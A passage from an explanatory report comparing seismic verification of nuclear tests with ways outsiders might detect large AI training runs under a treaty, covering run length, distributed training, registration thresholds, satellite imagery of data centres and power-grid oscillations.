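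Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a simple model. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date, and that the useful computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years then delivers an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

The first factor is the time spent computing, and the second is the penalty for starting early. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If only hardware improvements are counted, g is 0.28 and the best length is about 3.6 years. Including algorithmic progress shortens it to 1.2 years, and also including growing budgets shortens it to 6.5 months. In an analysis added in May 2026, the developer can spend those growing budgets on better chips during the run, and the best length is 10.2 months.

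Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. These rates make g about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At 8.6 months, the reference run would need about 11,000 chips and 11 megawatts. Long runs are also normal commercial practice. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, it will reach Epoch's limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029.

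A training run can continue past the best length, and it loses little useful computation if it ends within a year. Under the same formula, with g at 1.4, a one-year run still delivers 94 percent as much useful computation as a run of the best length. A two-year run delivers 46 percent and a three-year run 17 percent.

How well the model describes actual developers is in dispute. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested it against real training runs. A response published with that post still defends an upper limit of roughly a year, but concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A government training AI in secret would have no release date to meet. It might also have plenty of money and care mainly about keeping the site small, whereas the model assumes money is the constraint. If an agreement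 held back everyone else, there might also be no rival starting later with better methods. The one-year limit is therefore least reliable for secret government training runs, which are the most important ones for a verification system to detect.

Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length for a training run, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. At sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best length falls below six months. But better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, all of roughly three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need a third of that next year, or about 2,700 chips running for twelve months. Algorithmic progress therefore gives outsiders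 little lasting help, because it discourages slow runs but also lets developers reach the same capability with smaller ones.

Even so, a one-year limit would be useful. The reference run would need at least 8,000 chips, and stretching it from a month to a year could reduce its power draw only about twelvefold. That is close to the tenfold effect that American analysts in 1988 attributed to concealment of nuclear tests. But those analysts started with a measured detection threshold for unconcealed explosions, while nobody has yet established how the probability of detecting a training run depends on its power draw.

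### More time to detect a run, and to stop it

The length of a training run also helps monitors. A seismic network gets one chance to record an explosion, although other evidence may turn up later. A training run that lasts a year gives outsiders that long to notice a building, intercept a message or hear from an employee.

If monitors have a 10 percent chance of detecting a training run in any month, they have a 72 percent chance of detecting a twelve-month run before it ends, because the chance of missing it every month is 0.9^12, or 28 percent. The chance of detection is 27 percent for a three-month run and 10 percent for a one-month run. To reach the 90 percent that seismologists use, monitors would need 22 months at the same monthly rate, or a monthly chance of about 17.5 percent over twelve months.

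This calculation assumes that each month brings an independent chance of detection, which often won't be true. If analysts have already taken a site for an ordinary warehouse, they learn little from another picture of the same roof. Suppose half of all hidden sites each have a 20 percent chance of being detected every month, and the other half have no chance. The average chance in the first month is still 10 percent, but the chance over twelve months is only 47 percent, and it never passes 50 percent however long the monitors wait.

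The calculation also assumes that a slower run is as easy to detect in any given month as a faster one, although the slower run uses fewer chips and less power. How much a longer run helps monitors depends on how quickly detection gets harder as a site shrinks. Suppose outsiders have a 50 percent chance of detecting the 97-megawatt version during its single month. If the monthly chance falls in proportion to power, their chance of detecting the 8-megawatt version is about 4 percent a month and 40 percent over the year, so stretching the run helps its operator only slightly. If the monthly chance falls with the square of power, the chance over the whole year is 4 percent. If the smaller site falls below a sharp visibility limit, the chance is close to zero however long the run lasts.

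A nuclear test is over by the time anyone detects it, but a training run may still be under way, which gives governments a chance to stop it before it finishes. With a 10 percent chance of detection each month, they would have a 47 percent chance of detecting a year-long run in its first six months. They would then have to act fairly quickly. The United States did not publicly accuse China of a June 2020 test until February 2026. That case was unusually ambiguous, but even a small fraction of the delay would be longer than most training runs. If a run is stopped halfway, its operator still has a checkpoint and can resume later with half of the computation already done, unless inspectors find and secure every copy.

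## One explosion site and many data centres

An underground explosion sends waves in every direction, and stations thousands of kilometres apart record them at different times. Seismologists can use those times to work out where and when the explosion happened, but only because all the waves came from one place. A training run, however, can take place in several data centres at once.

### Finding one source from many recordings

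A good seismic station may detect tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many of them from nearby sources, and waves from different events can overlap in the same recording. Analysts therefore begin with association, which means working out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then solve for the event's place and time. For each station,

arrival time = origin time + travel time from the source to the station.

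The time a seismic wave arrives at a station depends on the source's latitude, longitude, depth and origin time. A computer starts with a guess for these four unknowns, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, compares the results with the recordings and adjusts the guess until the fit stops improving.

Each new station adds an equation without adding an unknown, because all the waves left the same place at the same moment. Three stations can be enough to locate an event, since many of the IMS's primary stations are arrays of sensors that also show which direction a wave came from. Further stations let analysts check the result. If no single source fits six arrival times, the analysts have probably grouped signals from different events and need to sort them again. Ten sources active at different times would mean 40 unknowns, and the analysts would also have to work out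 which signal came from which source.

The National Research Council attributes errors in location partly to the timing of weak signals and to imperfect knowledge of the rock. Waves in the uppermost mantle travel at about eight kilometres per second, so a timing error of one second can move the estimate by several kilometres. Analysts usually report an ellipse that probably contains the event. They have reduced the errors by calibrating against earlier events at known places and by mapping the rock with waves from many earthquakes. In Eurasia they can now locate even small events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the comprehensive ban allows for an on-site inspection. A circle of that area has a radius of 18 kilometres.

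### Why chips usually train close together

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the same batch of text. Each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups average these results before any of them starts the next step, so one slow link delays them all.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days. Training would require some 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

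Developers can avoid most of this traffic by synchronizing less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site takes many training steps on its own share of the data, then sends the other sites the total change in its weights. The sites combine these changes into a new shared model and continue training from there. The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which reduces traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can reduce traffic further by rounding the weight changes or sending only the largest ones.

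The original method still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that wait. A central program combines updates from whichever sites have sent them, and the others catch up later. With eight separate groups of chips, this method matched the benchmark results of ordinary training for models of up to nine billion weights.

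*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training across eight simulated data centres needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method. The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

### What splitting a run costs

Spreading a run over more sites wastes some computation, because each site trains for a while without the others' updates. A node is any group of chips that trains separately between exchanges of updates. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one node to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 nodes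 needs about six times as much as a centralized one.

At a factor of 1.5, a year-long reference run on eight sites would take about 12,000 chips instead of 8,000. Each site would have 1,500 chips and draw about 1.5 megawatts, less than a fifth of what the whole run would draw at one site. Splitting the run increases total activity but makes the largest piece an outsider could detect much smaller.

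At a factor of six, the same run would take about 48,000 chips. This estimate is uncertain because the best-documented pre-training runs have used at most about 20 copies of the model, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues to 10,000 copies. The penalty may also be shrinking. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with eight groups, although they too tested only small models.

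Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the machines doing this can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they do not have to exchange updates at every step. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computation in very large future runs to go to this kind of work and to generating synthetic data.

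### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed training run over ordinary internet connections. About 20 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They computed for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, and repeated the cycle, so their chips were training 94.5 percent of the time. At least 70 participants took part in total, joining and leaving as they pleased.

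The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. But Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Some tests have used larger models but far less computation. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a 100-billion-weight model on 48 chips in five American data centres. The developers divided the model into 16 slices, each on a different chip, instead of giving every participant a full copy. The system ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in a single data centre, and the developers stopped the run after two days to save money. The company 0G cites a 107-billion-weight test of its own system but presents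 it as a software demonstration, not a finished model.

The rule of thumb from pre-training (six times weights times tokens) shows how far these runs are from the reference run.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
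| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/150,000 |

Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch considers training at that scale technically feasible but doubts that the networks behind these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

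That is reassuring if the concern is volunteers overtaking the leading companies, but a run far behind the frontier could still violate a treaty with a fixed compute threshold. At twentyfold annual growth from Covenant-72B, volunteer runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. A government that already owned the chips would not have to recruit volunteers.

### Multi-campus training at large companies

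Leading AI companies have better links and far more chips, and several already train across sites. Google's first Gemini model is an early example. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing, cites the head of Google's cloud business as saying that the company trained it at multiple sites. The research firm SemiAnalysis later wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to extend large training runs from one site to several campuses.

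Splitting a training run between distant data centres need not slow it much. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site.

By late 2026 equipment makers were selling networks for this purpose. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) attributes the trend to the difficulty of powering and cooling so many chips in one data centre. Google Cloud advertises a network that can link 134,000 of its chips and can extend across several data centres. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Google's training and inference increasingly span multiple clusters, buildings and campuses.

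Not every company works this way. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse models in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several connected buildings operate as one machine. Outsiders could treat that campus as a single location.

Outsiders could hardly miss campuses of this size, but they would have trouble telling which ones were working together. Suppose two campuses each perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP under an agreement that limits each training run to 10^26 FLOP. Training two separate models would be legal, but training one model across both campuses would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and break the agreement. The buildings and their power use could be the same in both cases. Seismologists can group signals by checking whether they fit a common source, but outsiders have no comparable way to link the heat from one campus with the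 heat from another.

Epoch AI thinks governments could easily track training in data centres joined by dedicated fibre-optic cables. But methods that synchronize less often reduce the need for those cables, and an outsider can learn very little from finding an ordinary data link between two data centres.

Inspectors also have no single area to search when a training run is spread over several sites. The sites may be in different countries, and closing one may not stop the run. When Douillard's team disabled whole groups of chips, the rest kept training, and the disabled groups rejoined when they came back online.

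### A registration limit for small clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely, has studied the problem of many small sites. Its 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Chips would count as one cluster if they met any of three conditions:

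- they were in the same place;
- the links between their host machines had a total bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they were networked to perform a task together.

The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They wanted to leave ordinary computer owners alone while preventing anyone from linking unregistered machines to train a dangerous model.

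MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) identifies a gap in this definition. Many small nodes, each below the registration limit, could train a model together over slower connections. The third condition already made this illegal, but an inspector who found one node would see only a small set of chips, and the owner could deny that the node was part of anything larger. Whether the nodes belong together depends on what they are computing, and that is hard to establish from any one of them.

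To estimate how serious the gap was, MIRI reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates published results to larger networks. It then proposed a second limit, requiring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered. Some chips have more memory for their speed than the H100, so a limit on computing capacity alone allows more of them at each node. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many nodes.

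These estimates come from a summary of a forthcoming report and apply to networks larger than anyone has tried. They could change as training methods improve. A government that badly wanted the model might also pay twice as much. The larger number of nodes probably matters more, because each one is another place where someone could discover the operation.

### How likely someone is to talk

MIRI expects that an evader would need tens of thousands of nodes and would have to send technicians to set up and maintain each one. It argues that no government could be sure that every technician would keep quiet, particularly since the treaty would reward and protect informants. The United States and China could also order inspections, at random or where they suspected a violation, and evidence from one node might lead inspectors to the rest. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely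 to stay secret.

Spreading a training run across more nodes raises the chance that at least one is exposed. If each node independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure during the run, the chance that at least one is exposed is 33 percent with 4,000 nodes and 86 percent with 20,000. If the chance per node is 1 in 100,000, these figures fall to 4 percent and 18 percent. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it would presumably vary greatly between countries.

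The risks of exposure at different sites are also correlated. A small, carefully chosen staff could look after many sites, so a network of 20,000 nodes might have fewer than 20,000 potential informants. The staff might also know little, since a technician can replace a faulty machine without knowing what it is computing. But one well-placed informant could expose the entire network, including sites that no sensor would have found.

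MIRI's figure of tens of thousands also assumes that the evader keeps every node small enough to avoid registration. A government willing to break the registration rule too could use fewer, larger sites. Fewer technicians would then be involved, but an inspector who found one of the sites would immediately see a violation. In either case, the operator would need chips that other governments were not already tracking.

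MIRI's argument therefore depends on people coming forward and on inspectors being allowed in, whereas seismologists can locate an explosion even if everyone who worked on it keeps quiet. An informant can name a site and may be able to explain its purpose, which a seismometer cannot reveal. But the informant has to know about the operation and be willing to take the risk, and governments cannot calculate how often that will happen.

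## What satellites can and cannot tell about a data centre

Satellites can detect sunlight reflected from a data centre's roof and heat from its cooling plant without an informant inside or permission from the host government. For large sites that nobody has hidden, imagery therefore meets one of the seven conditions well, that the signal leaves the territory without the host's help. It does badly on another, that the size of the signal tracks the size of the limited quantity. The equipment outside a data centre indicates the most computing the site could do, whereas a compute threshold limits the computing actually done.

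### What is visible from orbit

Most commercial satellite images record visible and near-infrared light, so they look like photographs taken from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the resolution an analyst needs at about 50 centimetres of ground per pixel. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its catalogue of AI data centres, lists three features that together separate a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

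- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in rows along the walls;
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These rules of thumb can fail, because substations in China are often indoors and some sites draw power from a plant too far away to appear in the same image.

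Cooling is the most informative of the three because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives it 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

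Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95 percent fall within a factor of about 1.7. That is slightly more precise than the factor of two that the Office of Technology Assessment gave in 1988 for estimates of Soviet yields, so imprecision is not the main weakness of satellite imagery.

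Some satellites can also detect the heat. SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging company, released a picture of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, showing its cooling systems and substations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that thermal images could reveal which data centres are in use, because chips that run constantly may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day.

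Satellites can also detect the exhaust when a site burns gas for its electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating data centre in the United States. TEMPO scans the contiguous United States every hour, but each measurement covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, and the plant stands about 1.5 kilometres from the chips, across the state line in Mississippi. The emissions are evidence that a power station is burning gas, and a data centre running on grid power would produce no such plume.

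### How visibility falls with size

These methods work best at enormous sites. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a smaller facility would look like from outside, using manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How it compares with ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual, because the facility needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
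| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to the chillers on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Similar to the units on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The first two rows differ because distinctive cooling towers make financial sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A smaller facility would normally use less conspicuous equipment even if its owner had nothing to hide. The year-long reference run needs about 8 megawatts, which is within this range, so its site might or might not have such towers. Splitting the run among eight data centres would raise the total to about 12 megawatts, because split training is less efficient, but each site would draw only about 1.5 megawatts and its chillers would look unremarkable.

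Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence that satellites can find the larger data centres comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. In the test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

This is weak evidence for a detection threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 megawatts the test included. If there were ten, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true detection rate of 74 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent would take about 29 sites without a miss. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so sites might stop being visible anywhere in that range. The paper gives no false alarm rate either, so readers cannot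 tell whether the program could scan a whole country without flagging thousands of buildings by mistake.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis. They take it as proof that facilities of that size can be detected, but leave open whether analysts with more time, or intelligence agencies with secret capabilities, could find smaller ones.

A data centre well above 10 megawatts can also lack obvious outdoor fans, the feature analysts depend on most, even if nobody has tried to disguise it. Amazon's standard building has none, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

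Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. The smaller facility could complete the reference run in about ten months, and the larger in about a month. Seismologists could estimate how much their detection threshold rose when a test was muffled, but no comparable estimate exists for hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the question needs more research.

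### Finding a site and confirming one

A seismic network detects explosions even in places where nobody was looking, whereas satellite analysts usually begin with a tip. Epoch finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and its own earlier research, then uses imagery to locate and measure them. For example, its researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Knowing the county, they found a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

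The catalogue has grown quickly. When it launched in November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 sites, all in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated in July 2026 that the sites then in the catalogue housed about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. It now covers 99 sites and 46 percent of capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Part of the increase from 15 percent may come from the switch from counting chips to measuring computing capacity.

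Epoch has not tried to search the world systematically, so the 46 percent figure does not measure the chance of detecting a data centre. It looks for the largest sites first and mostly in the United States, where local governments publish permits online. A site may be missing from the catalogue only because Epoch has not looked for it yet. Coverage is also thinnest where a treaty partner would most need it. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably do better because they have more satellites and secret sources, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

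Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but the Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about unaided searching. Its analyst thinks that even data centres of 50 to 100 megawatts and above may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. The classifier result does not settle this disagreement, because recognising a data centre in a sample is much easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a middle position and expects satellite and aerial images to be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites, which would require a government's consent.

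### Ajman and Colossus

Analysts who know where to look can use satellite images to expose false or premature statements about a data centre. The Federation followed the construction of one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of five megawatts each and announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free, low-resolution satellite image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which supports the claim.

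Khazna's next announcement matches the satellite images less well. On 21 April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August, though "steel structures" may have meant something narrower to Khazna than to the analyst. Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Satellite images alone were enough to show that the original schedule was unrealistic.

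The Federation's other case is Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. Images show three substations. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, and the analyst inferred from its size that a newer one could supply about the same, which the utility later confirmed. The cooling equipment gave a rougher estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts in total, compared with a published capacity of 300.

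Colossus also provides the best example of overhead imagery revealing a violation. By the Federation's account, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, which a foreign government could not expect to arrange over a rival's territory. A satellite could probably have revealed the extra turbines too, since counting them requires only a clear view from above.

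In both cases the disputed facts were about physical objects, such as steel frames and turbines. The Federation concludes that imagery is more useful for tracking construction than activity inside a completed building, where the main visible changes may be cars arriving and leaving.

### Capacity and activity

A seismogram records a nuclear test itself, whereas a satellite image of a data centre shows only that a training run could happen there. Similarly, a picture of a drilled shaft at a nuclear test site would show only that a test was possible.

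Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's whole Omaha site, which includes the building with seven cooling towers, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, these could complete the reference run in about 15 days, or the equivalent of 25 such runs in a year. They could also spend the year answering users' questions without training anything. The cooling towers would look the same in either case, so the image is consistent with any amount of training from zero to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the site's user, but marks even that as speculative.

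Knowing who owns a data centre also reveals little about who uses it or for what. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 (formerly Colossus) and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. Such arrangements are often secret. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Some completed buildings may contain few chips or none. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Even full data centres use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch.

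Analysts can sometimes tell from satellite images that a data centre is running. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operational, partly because moving fan blades had left coloured streaks in a satellite image. Thermal images could provide similar evidence. But neither fan movement nor heat reveals what the chips are computing. The Texas data centre in SatVu's picture, for example, belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and its heat comes from computing unrelated to AI. Fluctuations in the power supply might offer more of a clue.

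### How useful an upper limit is

A data centre's capacity still limits what a developer could have trained there, and for some purposes knowing that limit is enough. A five-megawatt site with H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so it could not complete the reference run alone in that time. A site that was bare ground in January cannot have hosted a training run that month. Large data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, which gives outsiders a warning before training begins that a seismometer could not give before a nuclear test.

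An upper limit can also show that a claim is exaggerated. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch found cooling for only about 350 megawatts in satellite images, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since grown, and Epoch now puts its IT power at 1,246 megawatts.

The limit is less precise in FLOP than in megawatts, because satellites cannot see the chips inside, and chips vary in efficiency. By Epoch's estimates, each kilowatt of IT power supports about 1.2 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas but about 0.5 at Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could be wrong about computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

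An upper limit rarely settles whether anyone has broken an agreement at the large sites that satellites see best. A 50-megawatt data centre, small by the standards of Epoch's catalogue, could finish the reference run in about two months, so its capacity would not rule out a violation. The same is true of almost every other site in the catalogue. The limit is most informative about small facilities, which are the hardest to find. It also applies only to known sites, so the total capacity of a country's visible data centres does not limit how much training the country could do, unless other evidence, such as a count of its chips, shows that the total leaves little out.

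Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting capacity itself. Missiles in fixed silos were comparatively easy to monitor from outside because silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to confuse with civilian industry, according to research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that Daley cites. A ban on data centres above a certain size would likewise limit something satellites can measure. But, like a cap on computing speed, a ban strict enough to rule out the year-long reference run would close or break up nearly every site in Epoch's catalogue, including those that only serve users.

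## Power-grid oscillations as a signal that travels

A data centre's power draw may differ depending on whether its chips are training a model or answering questions, though its cooling towers look the same either way. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the whole site's demand rises and falls every second or few seconds. These swings are the closest thing a training run produces to a seismic wave, because the electricity grid can carry them a long way and someone elsewhere on the same grid could measure them without the data centre's help.

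### Why the power rises and falls

The chips synchronise after each training step, so thousands of them switch between high and low power together. They draw nearly their maximum power while computing and much less while exchanging results, when most of their circuits are idle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth these swings, reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80 percent within milliseconds.

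Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, work out what the grid experiences. They assume that an H100 draws 700 watts while computing and about 100 while waiting, and that a tenth of the electricity is lost on its way to the chip:

swing per chip = (700 − 100) / 0.9 ≈ 667 watts.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore swing by 66.7 megawatts, and the year-long reference run, on 8,000 chips, by about 5.3 megawatts. These are upper limits, because chips in real jobs do not fall all the way to idle. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of 30 percent, which would reduce the 5.3 megawatts to about 1.9.

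The frequency of the swing depends on how long a step takes. Ko and Zhu assume 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Chaudhary and colleagues consider steps of one to ten seconds, which gives 0.1 to 1 Hz. They also cite measurements from working clusters in which most of the swing's energy is between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

Inference usually has no such rhythm. Users send requests independently, so the peaks and dips largely cancel, and total demand follows the time of day. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a training cluster, which behaves as one very large load.

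### The Florida oscillation of 2019

All the generators on a power grid turn in step, and the transmission lines between them act somewhat like springs. After a disturbance, the generators in one region may speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and then the reverse. These oscillations occur at the grid's natural frequencies and normally die away within seconds. A load or generator that keeps pushing at nearly the same frequency sustains them and can make them much larger, which engineers call resonance.

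NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) lists the main natural frequencies of North America's grids as 0.16 to 0.33 Hz for the Eastern grid, 0.24 to 0.42 Hz for the Western grid and 0.6 to 0.75 Hz for Texas. NERC, the continent's grid-reliability body, wrote the report about an accident unrelated to AI.

On 11 January 2019, a bad electrical connection at a Florida power plant fed a false reading to the controls of a steam turbine. The turbine's valves began to shut and reopen about every four seconds (0.25 Hz), and its output swung by about 200 megawatts. Power flows in New England, more than 1,000 kilometres away, swung by about 50 megawatts. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes, until the plant's staff shut the turbine down.

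GridEye, a sensor network whose data came from the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recorded the oscillation far from the plant, at sites from Miami to New York. NERC judged it one of the most effective ways to see how far the disturbance extended. Finding the source was much harder. Grid operators had measurements from inside their own networks and good reason to share them, but most of their tools could not locate the source, and they confirmed its location only several hours after the oscillation had stopped.

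The conditions were also favourable. The turbine's frequency matched a natural one, and the plant stood in a part of the grid where that oscillation is easy to excite. The standard formula for a driven oscillator, which Chaudhary and colleagues apply to a grid with two regions, shows how much the match matters. The power that swings between the regions is proportional to

gain = f₀² / √((f₀² − f²)² + (2ζf₀f)²),

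where f₀ is the natural frequency, f is the frequency of the load and ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly the oscillation dies away. With f₀ at 0.25 Hz and ζ at 0.1, the gain is 5 for a load that cycles every four seconds and about 0.07 for one that cycles every second. The slower cycle sends 75 times as much power into the other region.

If the year-long reference run took place at the Florida plant's location and the response scaled in proportion, its 5.3-megawatt swing would cause a swing of about 1.3 megawatts in New England with four-second training steps, but less than 20 kilowatts with one-second steps. This calculation leaves out a real grid's natural frequencies near 1 Hz, although oscillations at those frequencies usually involve generators in one area.

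### Simulated grids and one real one

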